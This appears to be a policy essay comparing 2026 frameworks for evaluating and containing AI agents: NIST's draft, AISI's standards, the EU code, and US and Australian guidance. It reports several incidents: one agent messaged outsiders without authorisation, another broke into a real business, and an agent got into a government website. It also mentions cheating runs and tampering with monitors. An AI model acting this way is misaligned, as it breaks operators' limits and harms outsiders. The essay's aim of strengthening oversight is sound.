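Researchers at Princeton University welcomed NIST's draft of AI 800-2 but objected that it concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Their main criticism is that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, although repeated attempts also show whether an agent fails in the same places.

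Suppose two agents each score 70% on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30. The second has a 70% chance on every task. After one run they look the same. After five runs, which is how many the Princeton researchers use, the first agent has solved 70 tasks every time. The second has solved only about

100 × 0.7^5 = 17

tasks every time. A company could keep the first agent away from the 30 tasks it can't do, but it wouldn't know where to expect the second agent's mistakes.

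The researchers also want evaluators to deliberately vary the conditions, for instance by rewording the instructions, reordering the data or making a request fail. In their tests, agents often coped well with technical failures but failed when given the same instructions in different words, a weakness that an evaluator who tests only one prompt would miss.

The criticism is sound, though the researchers are recommending their own method, and five runs cost five times as much as one. An evaluator with four days can still learn a lot from two runs. In the example above, the first agent would get the same result on all 100 tasks in both runs. The second would get different results on about 42, since the chance of one success and one failure is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

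NIST's draft is less useful when people take part in a run. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft describes automated benchmarks as less suitable for evaluations with a human in the loop. One of the draft's nine practices covers debugging, including repairs to the set-up, but none focuses on when an operator may help or stop an agent.

### The International Network's July document

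AISI has coordinated the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Network's best-practice document builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

When evaluators find a fault in a test, they should document it, decide whether to repeat the affected part, and record what they did. They should also label each log as a debugging, development or final run. The label helps only if they attach it before the run starts, because otherwise an evaluator could call a disappointing final run a debugging run and try again.

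The document's glossary recommends preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and draft a report, before they start setting up the model. This would settle how to count cheating runs before anyone saw results as far apart as METR's 11 and 270 hours for Sol. Preparing early also saves time when a developer allows only a few days.

But the document leaves out agent evaluations, where most interventions happen, and doesn't specify what an evaluator with little money or time should do first. SecureBio had to make that decision when it cut its Astra test, and other evaluators could reasonably make different cuts.

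### AISI's standard for new tests

AISI has written stricter rules for people who want to add a test to its collection on autonomous systems. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, divides the rules into requirements and recommendations. A submitted test must score runs automatically. Its author must show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one example, and must check the logs by hand for tool failures and other faults that could lower a score.

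The rules on software are listed as recommendations but worded strictly. Authors must pin any software the test depends on to an exact version, so that a later update can't change the result. The test should need no manual set-up. If a manual step is unavoidable, the author must describe it, and AISI will try to automate it. Both rules remove a common source of accidental deviations, because an operator who sets up a test by hand can forget a step or do it differently the second time.

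The standard also advises authors to copy or simulate websites that may change, to make each task possible in theory, and to simulate dangerous actions instead of encouraging an agent to take them. AISI's July hacking test, with its live internet connection and faulty prompts, lacked some of these protections. The standard covers a different set of tests, so AISI may not have broken its own rule, but applying its advice to the cyber ranges would have reduced the risk.

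Black and colleagues wrote the standard when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. In June 2026 AISI released a newer engineering playbook, which it calls a snapshot of its current methods and plans to keep updating. The older standard keeps people out of the set-up and scoring but has no procedure for an operator who has to step in during a run. If one did, AISI would need to record the operator's actions separately from the logs of the agent's actions.

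### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a binding rule. Signing is voluntary, but the code describes how developers can meet legal duties under the AI Act. The International Network notes that an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result comes from the ability under test and not from a fault in the set-up or weak elicitation. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means that someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result, which is impossible if the report leaves out the budget or a hint from the operator.

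These principles would rule out many bad tests, including an "offline" test with an open internet connection. They don't settle practical disputes, such as whether a run that an operator stopped for safety counts as a failure. According to NPR, EU law recommends, but does not require, that large developers use third-party evaluators.

### Guidance on containing agents

After the summer's incidents, governments wrote new guidance on keeping agents inside their test environments. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices introduce the term "SI control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks the operator's limits by doing so. An event that nearly became one counts as a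 near-miss.

Mythos 5's messages to software maintainers fit this definition easily, because unauthorised contact with outsiders is one of the document's examples. Opus 4.7's break-in at the company with the matching name is harder to classify, because its developer could argue that the agent followed its prompt. But the definition also covers implicit limits, and no reasonable reader would think the exercise allowed an attack on a real business.

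According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have a policy for shutting down an agent if it does something unintended or if a monitor fails or is tampered with. They should preserve the model's weights and the test environment for investigators. Before they restart an agent, they should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work, and senior managers should be satisfied with the remaining risk. Under these practices, someone senior at OpenAI would have had to accept that risk explicitly before its cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

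A stop caused by a crashed monitor or a flooded data centre usually doesn't bias the score, unless the agent itself caused it by tampering. Evaluators should therefore record these causes separately, although the practices are mainly about security.

Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November. It covers tests where an agent has tools, passwords or network access, or where the evaluator has switched off safeguards to measure the most a model can do. It advises against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards, which fits the evidence from Mythos 5. It also advises evaluators to give agents short-lived passwords that are quick to cancel, and to make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.

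They should also rehearse an emergency shutdown. A rehearsal can reveal, for example, that the operator on duty at night lacks the password for the network controls. The guidance is mainly for security staff and senior managers, so an evaluator still needs a protocol for repeating or scoring runs that a shutdown interrupts.

| Document | Whom it binds | Repairs and deviations | Help or stopping during a run |
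|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Nobody | Find and fix faults, record settings | No separate practice |
| International Network's document | Nobody | Record the fault, the fix and any decision to repeat runs | Does not cover agent tests |
| AISI's coding standard | People who submit tests to one AISI collection | Prevent them through automation and fixed software versions | No procedure |
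| EU code | Developers that sign it | Results must be valid and reproducible | Not settled by those principles |
| US incident practices | Nobody | Check all controls before restarting | Shutdown policy and approval by senior managers |
| Australian guidance | Nobody | Learn from incidents and fix weaknesses | Operators able to stop tests, rehearsed shutdown |

An evaluator who followed all six documents would have good records and a safer sandbox, but would still have to write their own rules for helping an agent and for counting stopped runs. None of the documents covers both measurement and emergencies in much detail. One protocol should cover both, because stopping a run to protect outsiders also changes the score.

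### Australia's plan to make outside testing mandatory

Australia may soon go beyond guidance. On 10 November 2026 its government said it would propose a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce the rules with significant penalties, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The same day, the government released the 18 recommendations of a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website. It accepted all of them, including one to consider compulsory incident reports with deadlines.

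So far the plan has no draft text, no start date and no definition of which companies it would cover. A duty to allow evaluations would give outside testers a right that neither AISI nor SecureBio has. But unless the law sets conditions, a developer could allow four days with a version it doesn't plan to release, keep every safeguard on, forbid publication, and still claim to have allowed an independent evaluation. The law would need to set a minimum period, and AEF-1's 20 business days are a reasonable starting point. It would also need to give evaluators the final model, access without safeguards where the test requires it, and the right to publish their results after removing dangerous details.
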